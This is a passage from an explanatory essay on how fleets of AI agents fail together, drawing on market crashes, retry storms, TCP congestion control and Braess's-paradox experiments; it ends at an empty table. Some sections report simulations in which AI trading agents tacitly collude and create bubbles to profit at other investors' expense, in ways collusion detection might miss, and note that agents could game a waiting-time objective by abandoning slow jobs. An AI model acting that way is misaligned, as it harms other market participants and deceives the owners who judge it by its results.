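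Neither team compared the models with people, but Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, did. They asked people and sixteen language models to name, for example, a letter or a city, with no reward for matching anyone else. Every model was substantially more likely to match another copy of itself than two people were to match each other. (The models also had more trouble than people in choosing differently when that was the goal.)

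### What similarity does to hiring and markets

Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated errors would affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and unrelated. This fits the concern of Bommasani and colleagues, although some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable.

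The results for firms were less clear. When each firm could hire only one person, firms hired the weakest people if they all used the same randomly chosen model. They hired the best people if they used the latest models from several companies. Those models were more correlated than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

Evidence from real markets is thinner. Meng and Chen's *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models investors whose AI systems produce correlated signals. In their model, systemic risk grows more than proportionally with the share of investors using AI. According to *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026), Meng and Chen tested the model on holdings US institutions report to regulators. Ballestero and colleagues cite field evidence that access to generative AI led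 to monoculture in cryptocurrency markets. These studies are about many investors adopting AI, so they are only indirect evidence about fleets of copies.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that AI agents in simulated markets were more correlated when they ran on capable models from different companies than when they ran on weak models from the same company. If real markets are similar, mixing providers may do little to prevent crashes.

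### Same model, different actions

Most of these studies measured answers to isolated questions. Agents in a fleet act repeatedly and change their environment as they do, and they may become less alike over time.

Firms with the same algorithm can use it differently. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that total welfare can rise dramatically when firms use the algorithm's ranking strategically instead of simply following it. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents began in extreme agreement about whom to hire. Whether the agreement lasted depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded, not on which models the agents used.

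*Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) found that copies of one model can differ enough to cause a traffic jam. Qi and Guan simulated 22 cars on a 230-metre circular road, based on a 2008 experiment in which human drivers produced stop-and-go waves without an obstacle. Copies of the language model GLM-4-Flash, all given the same prompt, drove the cars and adjusted their speed every half-second, while a conventional program prevented collisions.

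Ten seconds into one run, three cars had almost the same speed and nearly equal gaps ahead. Two of the copies slowed slightly and the third sped up. In about 18% of that run's decision rounds, at least one pair of cars in similar conditions made opposite adjustments. These differences gradually closed the gaps between cars until some braked hard, which sent stop-and-go waves around the ring. The average speed was 5.4 metres per second, compared with 7.8 when a standard car-following formula drove every car.

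Simple randomness does not seem to explain the waves. Speeds varied by about 2.1 metres per second with the language model, but by only 0.16 when Qi and Guan added random noise to the formula. Raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.1 to 0.9 made only about an 11% difference. The copies also had no lasting differences in behaviour, since no car kept the same bias across five runs.

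Five cars driven by the model caused congestion in 6 of 11 runs when the formula drove the other 17. With only ten cars on the road, traffic kept flowing even when the model drove all of them, because the gaps were large enough to absorb the differences.

This is good evidence that copies do not always act in unison. But none of the six control experiments included a mixture of models, so it does not show whether a mixture would have driven better or worse. The waves also came from one model in a simulation, and other models might drive more consistently.

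The comparison with the formula is a bigger problem for the sameness view. The 22 cars used the same formula and settings, so they were about as alike as possible, yet traffic flowed smoothly. On a ring road, everyone benefits when all the cars keep the same speed, whereas agents sharing two servers need to spread out. Sameness is harmful only when agents need to do different things, and even then copies of some models manage to, as copies of GPT-6 Luna did in the server experiment. So an operator can't infer a fleet's correlation from its agents sharing a model, and has to measure it on the task they will do.

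## The view that synchronised automation is the cause

A synchronised trigger is a rule, threshold or timer that sets off many agents at once. On this view, fleets fail when such triggers cause more activity than a market or server can handle in the time available, even if the agents have different models and opinions. Most of the evidence comes from financial markets, where automated rules have been reacting to each other's effects since the 1980s.

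### Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a strategy for limiting investors' losses. Carlson (2007) explains in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that a computer model calculated how much of a portfolio to keep in shares at each market level, with less in shares as prices fell and more as they rose.

In a simple version of the rule, a fund worth $100 million must not fall below $80 million, so it keeps three times the difference, or $60 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $54 million and the fund $94 million. The fund is now only $14 million above its minimum, so it can hold only 3 × $14 million = $42 million in shares and sells $12 million worth. This works well for one fund, because the sale hardly affects prices in a large market.

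It works less well if many funds do it, because their sales push prices down and the rule then calls for more sales. Suppose a 1% fall makes these funds sell enough to lower prices by a further κ%. That triggers another round of sales, which lowers prices by κ²%, and so on. If κ is less than 1, the total fall is

1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ) per cent.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, calls κ the loop gain. A 1% fall becomes 2% with a loop gain of 0.5, 5% with 0.8, and 20% with 0.95. The loop gain is proportional to the share of the market that follows the rule, so doubling that share can more than double the total fall. For example, doubling the loop gain from 0.4 to 0.8 triples the total fall.

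By October 1987, investors were using such formulas to manage $60–90 billion of shares. On 12 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that in a falling market the formulas "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". Prices began to fall two days later, after news of a large trade deficit and of a bill to end tax breaks for takeovers. By Friday the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had lost more than 9% in a week, and the insurers had sold less than their models prescribed. Some institutions guessed that the insurers had more to sell, and sold before them.

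The insurers mostly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. On Monday 19 October the futures market opened on time with heavy selling, but at ten o'clock shares making up 30% of the S&P 500's value had still not started trading. Other programs, which profited from gaps between futures and share prices, sold shares, and this spread the fall to the stock exchange. When shares opened much lower, the insurers' models prompted another round of sales. The S&P 500 fell by about 20% that day and its futures by 29%. According to Carlson, ten sellers accounted for half of the futures volume not traded by market makers, and many of them provided portfolio insurance.

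Economists still disagree about how much of the crash this explains. Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that insurers sold only 0.2% of the market's value on 19 October. They doubted that selling one share in 500 could lower prices by 20%. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that moving a busy market takes much less selling than economists usually assume. By their formula, the insurers' $13.75 billion of sales over four days would have lowered prices by about 17%, but the Dow Jones index fell by 32%. The formula extrapolates a long way, from trades in individual shares to the whole market, and even if it is right, about half of the fall needs another explanation. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest bad news, breakdowns in the trading systems and the speed of the selling.

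### The quantitative funds in August 2007

The funds that lost money in August 2007 were competitors. They used statistical models to buy some shares and bet against others, so that movements in the whole market would have little effect on them. From 6 to 9 August, some of the most successful funds reported record losses. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week.

Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, think the trouble started when one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses in a different market. The sales moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio. Those funds then sold too, which caused further losses and sales.

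Borrowing makes this loop much stronger. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own money and $80 million of investments, and its lenders won't let it hold investments worth more than eight times its own money. If the investments lose 2%, the fund has $8.4 million of its own money and can hold only $67.2 million of investments. It must therefore sell $11.2 million of the $78.4 million it has left, or about a seventh.

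Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated typical strategies on market data. The simulated losses suggested a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August that lasted until 1 p.m. From 8 August, traders who normally made money by buying what others wanted to sell also seem to have withdrawn, which made the losses worse. The strategies recovered sharply on 10 August. Khandani and Lo call their account speculative and tell readers to be sceptical.

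An earlier paper with the same title, also by Khandani and Lo, quotes Goldman's finance chief on "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If prices followed a normal distribution, even one such move would be practically impossible, so the risk models were probably wrong. One analyst said at the time that the models did not allow for quantitative funds becoming a risk to each other.

This episode also supports the sameness view. If the funds had held different shares, the first sales would have hurt few of them. But if they had not needed to reduce their borrowing, they could have kept their shares until prices recovered a few days later.

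### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already down on 6 May 2010, partly because of rumours that Greece would default. That afternoon a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 worth roughly $50,000 each. The table is based on a joint report by staff of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes at length.

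| Time (Eastern, p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers and build up a holding of about 3,300. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of these contracts. In the same three minutes they trade nearly 140,000, largely buying and reselling. |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds. |
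| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and E-mini prices steady and then rise. |
| 2:40–3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price. |

The E-mini fell by about 5% in the five minutes before the pause. Meanwhile, falling share prices triggered many small investors' stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level.

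Each minute, the company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold little for long, can raise volume without adding to demand, so tying sales to volume is less cautious than it sounds. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If they then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 60,000, it sells 5,400, even though nobody new wants to buy. In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), Marron calls this positive feedback and treats it as the short explanation of the crash.

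The company sold the 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, it had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume.

### The dispute over what caused it

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, objected that the order was a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of that day's volume. Even while the program was running, it accounted for less than 9% of trading.

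The program's share of volume is a poor measure of its effect, though, because its rule kept that share steady however fast it sold. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicts that an order of this size, sold at a normal pace, would lower the price by only 0.6%, but the actual fall was 5%. They think the speed of the sale explains much of the difference. The program sold about fifteen times faster than comparable orders had, and in one of their models the temporary effect on price grows in proportion to speed. That would imply a fall of about 9%, which is more than actually occurred.

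But the order can't be the whole explanation. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when the exchange paused trading, and it sold the other 40,000 in the next few minutes, while prices were recovering. So it was selling faster during the recovery than during the fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that traders at first took the rapid selling as a sign of terrible news, then bought again when no such news arrived.

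Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices during the crash, although many people had blamed these traders for pulling out of the market. They used records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, from more than 15,000 accounts, and classified 16 of the accounts as high-frequency traders. They then compared these accounts' holdings with prices, second by second. The 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, either on the earlier days or on 6 May. They had also tended to sell just before small price drops on ordinary days, and they kept doing so during the crash.

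This result is troubling for anyone who tests software before releasing it. The high-frequency programs did not malfunction. Someone who had watched them for three calm days could have predicted their behaviour in the crash fairly accurately, but not its effect on a market that had almost run out of buyers.

Other accounts put less weight on the sale. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, argue that the links between markets broke. Normally, if E-minis become cheap, some traders buy them and sell the matching shares elsewhere, which spreads the selling pressure across markets. Without those traders, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in one market. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article on this research, prices on different exchanges stopped matching just before the crash, and the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash. Menkveld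 and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive. The US government later alleged that spoofing by the trader Navinder Sarao, who placed orders he intended to cancel, had contributed to the crash.

The flash crash is poor evidence of what happens when algorithms are too much alike, though people sometimes cite it as an example. Kirilenko and colleagues grouped the high-frequency accounts together, so their results do not show how similar the individual programs were. The official explanation involves several quite different rules: a volume-based target, limits on how much a trader will hold, trading on price gaps between markets, and stop-loss orders. None would have been very dangerous alone, but they reacted to one another's effects within minutes, before people could step in.

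### Opinions or automation?

Nobody can rerun these episodes with different opinions and the same rules. Kohli made that comparison in a simulated market of 20 shares, where AI advisers managed part of investors' money. Formulas stood in for the language models. The advisers' opinions were so correlated that, at today's concentration of chatbot use, they were equivalent to about two independent advisers. Many advisers also had automatic risk rules. Half cut their clients' holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved them once a client had lost 15%.

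Kohli measured how far the advisers themselves pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Moving all the advisers to one model did not make these falls larger. Opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while the risk rules moved it out of shares. But the falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large when advisers checked risk daily and traded at once as when advisers with the same opinions reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates.

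Sharing a model was dangerous when the model was wrong. When the largest provider served 80% of advisers, a burst of false bad news that reached only its advisers lowered the market by 1.05%. With ten providers of equal size, the same error at one of them lowered it by 0.19%. The first result also depends on having many shares to choose from. In a market with a single asset, acting on an opinion about that asset means entering or leaving the market, so shared opinions could cause a sell-off even without risk rules.

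Feedback seems to have had little effect in this simulation. Under deliberately severe settings, the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06, enough to make a fall about 6% larger. Kohli also built an index to predict which simulated markets would have the worst falls, and it predicted them equally well without the loop gain. Most of the damage therefore probably came from many advisers selling at once, rather than from sales that triggered more sales.

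When Kohli replayed historical prices with advisers managing 10% of the market, the advisers deepened the fast 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, the same rules did almost no harm. They slightly raised the lowest point, because the advisers sold early and had begun buying again before prices reached the bottom.

### Algorithms that absorb shocks

A defender of automated trading could reply that these disasters are rare, and that algorithms usually buy when others need to sell. There is good evidence for the second claim even in the crashes. On the days before the flash crash, about half of the high-frequency traders' volume came from standing offers that other people accepted. As prices fell on 6 May, they and the slower market makers bought more than they sold. Traders who worked across several markets took on most of the remaining imbalance. On 20 October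 1987, when the New York exchange kept arbitrage programs off its automated order system, futures and share prices became partly disconnected. Carlson notes that those programs would usually have bought futures and eased the pressure on that market.

But this help has a limit. During the fall in 2010, large investors wanted to sell about 34,000 more contracts than other large investors wanted to buy. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000. Programs with such limits can absorb thousands of small shocks and then all reach their limits in a large one. In 2007, simulated profits from supplying liquidity were also positive before and after the week of the losses but negative during it, so traders had the least reason to help when funds most needed buyers.

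Crashes can also happen without computers. Three days after the 1987 crash, S&P 500 futures fell by 22% at the opening and recovered within about two hours. The main known cause was the sale of 2,400 contracts through a human broker by a customer whom the press identified as George Soros. In 1929, many people had bought shares with borrowed money, and their lenders required them to sell as prices fell. Clerks could apply this requirement, and it made many people sell at the same time. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate that it produced sales worth 265% of an average day's trading in the last week of October. Their formula predicts a fall of 46%, but prices fell by about 25%. They suggest the fall was smaller partly because bankers and the New York Federal Reserve provided credit, which let brokers spread the sales over five weeks.

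A trigger's danger depends on how much it releases and how quickly. Automation speeds up the release and makes it easier for many people to adopt the same rule.

### Retry storms

Computer networks have the same problem, even though no prices are involved. Educated Guesswork's *Self-Driving Vehicles, Monoculture, and You*, prompted by dozens of Waymo cars a day turning round in one San Francisco driveway, describes how all of a busy server's clients lose their connections when it restarts and try to reconnect at once. This rush, which engineers call a thundering herd, can bring the server down again, even though retrying immediately is the quickest way for any single client to reconnect.

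The rush can outlast the fault. Suppose a server can do 100 units of work a second. Completing a request takes 1 unit, and refusing one takes 0.2, because the server still has to receive it and reply. Clients send 80 new requests a second and repeat every failed request one second later. In normal operation the server completes all 80 and has 20 units of capacity left.

If the server stops for one second, it receives 80 new requests and 80 repeated ones when it returns. When A requests arrive in a second and A is more than 100, the server can complete only 125 − A/4 of them, because refusing the others takes up the rest of its time. With 160 requests it completes 85, slightly more than the 80 new ones arriving each second, so the backlog shrinks. After a two-second outage, it receives 240 requests and completes 65, so the backlog grows.

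| Seconds since the server returned | Requests after a 1-second outage | Completed | Requests after a 2-second outage | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 85 | 240 | 65 |
| 3 | 149 | 88 | 274 | 57 |
| 5 | 131 | 92 | 326 | 43 |
| 7 | 104 | 99 | 409 | 23 |
| 9 | 80 | 80 | 538 | 0 |

The server recovers by itself below a tipping point of 180 requests a second. Above it, the server eventually spends all its time refusing requests, even though the original fault lasted only two seconds. Engineers call this a metastable failure, meaning that the overload sustains itself after its cause has gone. It ends only if something reduces the load, for example if clients wait longer after each failed attempt. Early versions of TCP, the protocol that controls much of the internet's traffic, could fail in a similar way. The network filled mostly with data that computers were resending, and almost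 nothing useful got through.

Self-interest can also contribute. In the example, each extra request to the overloaded server reduces the number of requests other clients complete by 0.25. Educated Guesswork points out that a client that keeps trying gets in sooner if everyone else waits. As with selfish routing, though, an unchanged default retry setting is enough to cause this harm, without any selfish motive.

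AI agents that share a rate limit could cause such a storm, depending on how much work the provider does for each failed call. If the provider can refuse calls with almost no work, a backlog delays the fleet but the service keeps working at full speed. Timeouts are more dangerous. When an agent gives up on a slow call and sends it again, the provider may still produce the first answer, which nobody reads. Retries can also multiply, because an agent's calls often pass through several layers of software. If the network library, the tool and the agent itself each make three attempts, one persistent fault produces 27 calls.

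The limit can also trigger simultaneous calls. Suppose 1,000 agents share an allowance of 600 calls a minute and are all waiting for it to reset. If they all call as soon as it does, they use up the minute's allowance almost at once and 400 of them get another refusal. Even a refusal can synchronise agents that were not waiting for a set time, as happened to the rejected agents in the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues.

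Nobody could tell the sellers in the market crashes to take turns, but a company that runs every agent in a fleet could give each one its own time to call.

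## The view that identical agents are easier to coordinate

A company that runs every agent in a fleet can decide what each one tries to achieve. On this view, fleets fail because each agent looks after only its own job, and the solution is to give them all one objective, such as the lowest total waiting time. Each agent would then take into account the delays it causes others, because those delays would count against the shared objective. Having identical agents would also help, since the operator would have only one design to change.

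For example, in the Braess network with 18 agents, an agent would cross the bridge only if crossing did not raise the fleet's total travel time, so two to four would cross instead of all 18.

### Charging each agent for its effect on the total

A common objective is harder to use if agents have to learn from experience. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, studied this problem in simulated networks with an agent on every router (a device that forwards data). Routers conventionally send their packets (small blocks of data) along the path with the lowest cost for those packets. This can lead to Braess's paradox even if every router has perfect information about current costs.

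An agent can have trouble telling whether its own choice helped if every agent is judged by the total wait, which is the obvious solution. Suppose the thousand agents in Pigou's example are judged this way, and each picks the new tool with a probability of 75%. The total wait then varies by about 7 minutes from round to round by chance, while one agent's switch to the old tool lowers it by only half a minute.

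Wolpert and Tumer instead judge each agent by the difference it makes:

charge to an agent = total cost − total cost if that agent were absent.

They call this "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. The second term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any choice that lowers its charge lowers the total by the same amount. The calculation also holds the other agents' choices fixed, so nobody has to predict how they would have reacted to the agent's absence.

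When 750 agents use Pigou's new tool, each is charged about 1.5 minutes, with 0.75 for its own wait and 0.75 for the delay it causes others. The charge on the old tool is 1 minute. Other agents' random choices change the new tool's charge by only about 0.03 minutes, so the benefit of switching to the old tool is now easy to see. The two charges become equal when 500 agents use each tool, which is the joint optimum.

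Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on four networks where they knew shortest-path routing could produce Braess's paradox. One had the same layout as Braess's own network. The table shows the average cost per packet in that network before and after they added a link.

| Load | Shortest path, before | Shortest path, after | Designed charge, before | Designed charge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
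| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

The results cover 26 combinations of costs and traffic levels across all four networks. New links raised costs in 18 of these with shortest-path routing, by as much as 31%, and in five with the designed charge, by at most about 7%.

The agents' learning method was crude, though, so Wolpert and Tumer replaced about half of its decisions with ones calculated from full knowledge of the network's loads. Without those replacements, the agents did worse than shortest-path routing on the network with the most choices. Relying on full knowledge is less of a problem for a company that can see what all its agents are doing than for routers with many owners.

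### Ants with a common interest

A common interest doesn't guarantee a good result if individuals ignore crowding when they make decisions. Das Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants*, disturbed the nests of sixteen ant colonies and watched them move. In this species, *Diacamma indicum*, a few leaders go back and forth, guiding the others to the new nest one at a time. The whole colony benefits from a quick move.

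Eight colonies had two routes, each with a wide stretch and a shorter, narrow one. The leaders used both routes about equally. The other eight colonies also had a bridge that let ants combine the two narrow stretches into a shorter route. Most leaders took this shorter route, where they met oncoming ants and got in each other's way. On average, the colonies with the bridge took longer per ant to move.

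Leaders choose their routes independently, without colony-level communication. Das Bairagya and colleagues reproduced their choices with a simple model in which a leader explores at random, is most likely to find the shortest route first, and reuses a route it knows with probability 0.69.

They conclude that Braess's paradox can occur without selfishness. However, the ants in their model never compare travel times, and the experiment did not test whether a single ant could have saved time by switching. The slowdown could therefore result from habit rather than an equilibrium. Under either explanation, telling every agent to "help the fleet" may not prevent a slowdown if the agents still choose tools the same way.

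### The Internet's congestion collapse

The Internet provides a much larger example of a shared rule that does respond to crowding. In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced much of the problem to how computers implemented TCP.

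A computer using TCP resends a packet if no acknowledgement arrives in time. The recommended timer allowed too little for variation in delays, so once a network was more than about 30% loaded, computers began resending packets that were merely late. Those copies added to the load and caused further delays. Computers also tended to start a transfer with a burst of packets. On one common type of connection, eight packets would arrive at 200 times the rate the path could carry.

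Jacobson and Karels's remedy relied on each computer limiting its own traffic. They improved the timer and made computers wait exponentially longer after repeated failures. They also limited each sender's window, the number of packets it can have in transit at once. In what they called slow start, a new connection begins with a window of one packet and roughly doubles it every round trip. Once the window reaches a size that is probably safe, the sender adds only one packet per round trip. The sender treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and halves its estimate of the safe size.

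This pattern of slow growth and sharp cuts is called additive increase and multiplicative decrease. Suppose two senders, A and B, share a link that loses packets when their windows add up to 32. Each adds one packet per round trip, and both halve their windows at each loss. (The example leaves out slow start.)

| Loss | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
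| Second | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Third | 18 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| Fourth | 17 | 15 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

When the senders each add one packet to their windows, the gap between the windows stays the same, but when they each halve their windows, the gap halves too. The senders therefore approach equal shares without exchanging messages or knowing how many others there are.

Queues grow exponentially on an overloaded network, so senders must make proportional cuts to slow down at least as fast. Proportional increases would be a mistake because it is easy to overload a network and hard to clear the queues afterwards. Jacobson and Karels chose to halve the window partly because a loss on an established connection probably meant that another connection had just started, leaving half the capacity for each.

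They tested the changes with four transfers over one slow link. With the old software, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, and one transfer got less than a tenth of its fair share. With the new software, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the transfers used the link's full capacity, but two ran at 8 kilobytes per second and the other two at 4.5. The slower pair were sending to computers with older software, which delayed acknowledgements, making traffic burstier and causing more losses.

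This is good evidence that sameness is not harmful in itself. Computers following similar faulty rules caused the collapse, and having them all follow a better rule fixed it. Adding variety would not have stopped them from resending data too soon.

### Who keeps to the rule?

However, a sender can gain by breaking the rule, so the cure is not an equilibrium. If A keeps its window at 24 and ignores losses while B follows the rule, B's window moves between 4 and 8. A's window would average only about 12 if both followed the rule. But if B copies A, they try to keep 48 packets in transit on a link that can handle fewer than 32. An application can also gain while following the rule on every connection. In the test by Spang and colleagues, applications that opened two connections got twice the throughput.

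Floyd (1999), in a draft of the Internet's guidance on congestion control, credited TCP's algorithms with preventing another collapse but warned that traffic without congestion control could still cause one. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* argued for stronger incentives to use congestion control as the Internet community grew. Jacobson and Karels had already noted that senders alone could not ensure fair shares, and they wanted routers to discard most of the packets from any computer that took more than its share.

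An operator that writes the rule for every agent in its fleet doesn't have this problem, as long as no one else uses the resource.

### Steering agents with signals

Some operators can't change their agents' goals, perhaps because customers set them. Carissimo and colleagues tried to improve the result on Braess's network by changing only what agents were told. They simulated 100 to 900 simple learning agents. Each agent kept a table rating every route under each signal, based on its experience, and usually took the route rated highest for the current signal. The signals had no built-in meaning and could have been colours.

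A recommender chose the signal for each agent, and the signal determined which row of the table the agent would consult. It could pick a row in which a socially useful route currently looked best. It could also choose which row would record a bad experience on the bridge, so that the agent rated the bridge worse than it was.

With 93 signals, the agents came very close to the joint optimum, where the average travel time is 1.5, compared with 2 at equilibrium. With three signals, they did about as well as with none. Random signals gave the worst results.

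The method needs many signals because each one adds a row to an agent's table, and the desired route might rank first in that row. The signals must also vary over time, since an agent that always sees the same signal learns as if it had no signal. The hardest requirement is that the recommender must know every value in every agent's table, which Carissimo and colleagues say will not happen in practice. A fleet's operator might get closer to this knowledge than an outsider, because it can test copies of its own agents, but a language model has no such table to read.

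Carissimo and colleagues also suspect that signals can't steer agents that reliably learn which action is best for them. On Braess's network, the bridge is always the quickest route for an individual, so the recommender succeeds by keeping agents mistaken about which route is quickest. The researchers warn that a recommender could use the same technique for other purposes.

### Several owners and wrong objectives

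Many resources that agents use, such as APIs, roads and markets, serve more than one owner. Suppose Pigou's thousand agents are divided equally among several owners, and each owner minimises the total wait of its own agents.

| Owners | Agents on the new tool | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 667 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 800 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 909 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 999 or 1,000 | about 1 |

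Each owner takes into account the delays its agents cause one another but ignores those they cause other owners' agents. Coordination still brings most of the possible benefit with two owners, but only about a third of it with ten.

Coordination may also mainly benefit agents outside the coordinated group. If one owner coordinates 500 agents while the other 500 choose for themselves, the owner does best by moving 250 of its agents to the old tool. Its agents' average wait then falls from 1 minute to 0.875, but the uncoordinated agents' wait falls to 0.75. So an owner might reasonably leave the coordinating to someone else.

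Even a single owner can choose the wrong objective. If the owner rewards a fleet for keeping total waiting time low, agents can improve the score by abandoning slow jobs. Wolpert and Tumer describe a less obvious mistake, in which routing that minimises delay for today's traffic is still wasteful over time because it leaves queues that hold up later traffic.

A rule that works now may also need to change when the environment changes. Jacobson and Karels thought an increase of one packet per round trip was "almost certainly too large", and that it should be about a quarter of a packet if routers began to signal congestion earlier. In a uniform fleet, every agent would have the same badly chosen setting.

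### Coordination against outsiders

A fleet's joint optimum accounts only for harm to its own agents, so agents that coordinate well may do so in ways that harm everyone else.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) simulated speculators that learned to trade by trial and error. Without agreeing or communicating, the speculators came to trade less aggressively against one another. This earned them more than they would have made by competing, but it also made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

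Goldstein (2026), in a presentation at a European Central Bank forum, describes two ways this happened. When prices contained little random noise, speculators held back while prices looked normal and traded aggressively when they did not, which punished any speculator that stopped holding back. When prices contained a lot of noise, speculators gave up too soon on aggressive strategies that had done badly by chance. Goldstein calls the first "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

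Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, went further by letting speculators plan ahead. The simulated market also contained investors who buy when prices rise and sell when prices fall, as the portfolio insurers did in 1987. The speculators learned to buy heavily together, which drew these investors in and created a bubble, and then to sell together at those investors' expense. They also learned to do the reverse, pushing prices too low.

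The speculators found strategies that let them coordinate, using rules triggered by prices, even though this should be difficult. Each speculator has a reason to abandon the plan once a bubble is large, and if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish one that abandoned it earlier. When many other investors were following price movements, these strategies made the market much more fragile.

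All this happened in simulations, and Goldstein says limited data make it hard to study in real markets. But the speculators' profits would look like success to anyone who judges a fleet by its owner's results. Existing methods of detecting collusion might also miss it because, as Goldstein points out, they rely on evidence of explicit communication or shared intent.

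## Do AI agents settle into the worse outcome when a route is added?

The views described so far lead to different predictions for Braess's network with 18 agents. If self-interest determines the outcome, all 18 should take the bridge, where each has a cost of 360 instead of the 300 it would have without the bridge. If the outcome depends on the agents being copies of one model, they should crowd onto whichever route looks best at the moment, with or without a bridge. If the agents share an objective, they should leave the bridge almost empty.

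Theory alone can't settle this, because whether agents ever reach an equilibrium depends on how they choose and what they learn.

### What people do

In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) tested the 18-person network in a laboratory and paid people according to their results. Participants chose routes for 40 rounds without the bridge and 40 rounds with it. Without the bridge, they split almost exactly in half. With it, an average of 14.82 out of 18 took the bridge, and the number slowly rose towards 18. At that average, a trip costs about 336.

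Some participants had the bridge first and others second, but this made no difference to their choices. People who had just done better for 40 rounds without the bridge still took it when it appeared.

*Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) used a larger network with four routes, where adding two links raises the equilibrium cost from 190 to 240. The participants were 180 students in ten groups of 18. After 50 rounds with the added links, only two or three people in a typical group still used the old routes, and the average cost was about 235.

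The members of these groups behaved very differently from one another. In one typical group, one person never changed route on either network, while four others switched in almost every round. So, as the self-interest view predicts, a group can reach a bad equilibrium even if its members are not alike.

In principle, people who play repeatedly could do better by staying off the new links and punishing anyone who used them. None of the groups managed this. Gisches and Rapoport suggest that the groups were too large or that 60 rounds were too few.

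The harm can also be larger than in Braess's example. *The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities* (Mark, Seale and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on a network where travellers could help as well as hinder each other. People found the best equilibrium in nine of ten sessions before a new link was added. After the link was added, their travel costs rose by 37% on average.

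### Eighteen copies of GPT-4o

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, repeated Rapoport's experiment with 18 agents that all ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They kept the costs, the number of rounds and most of the instructions the same. One group of agents had the bridge in every round and another never had it.

A language model doesn't remember earlier rounds, so each prompt has to include a record of them. Goodyear and colleagues varied this record in three ways. It was either a full transcript, including the agent's own earlier reasoning, or a short summary. It showed either the agent's payoffs or its regret, meaning how much more the agent would have earned on the best route if nobody else had changed routes. And it listed either the agent's own past routes alone or those routes and how many agents had taken each route.

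Together these make eight versions. The table shows the average number of agents on the bridge in each.

| What the record showed | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
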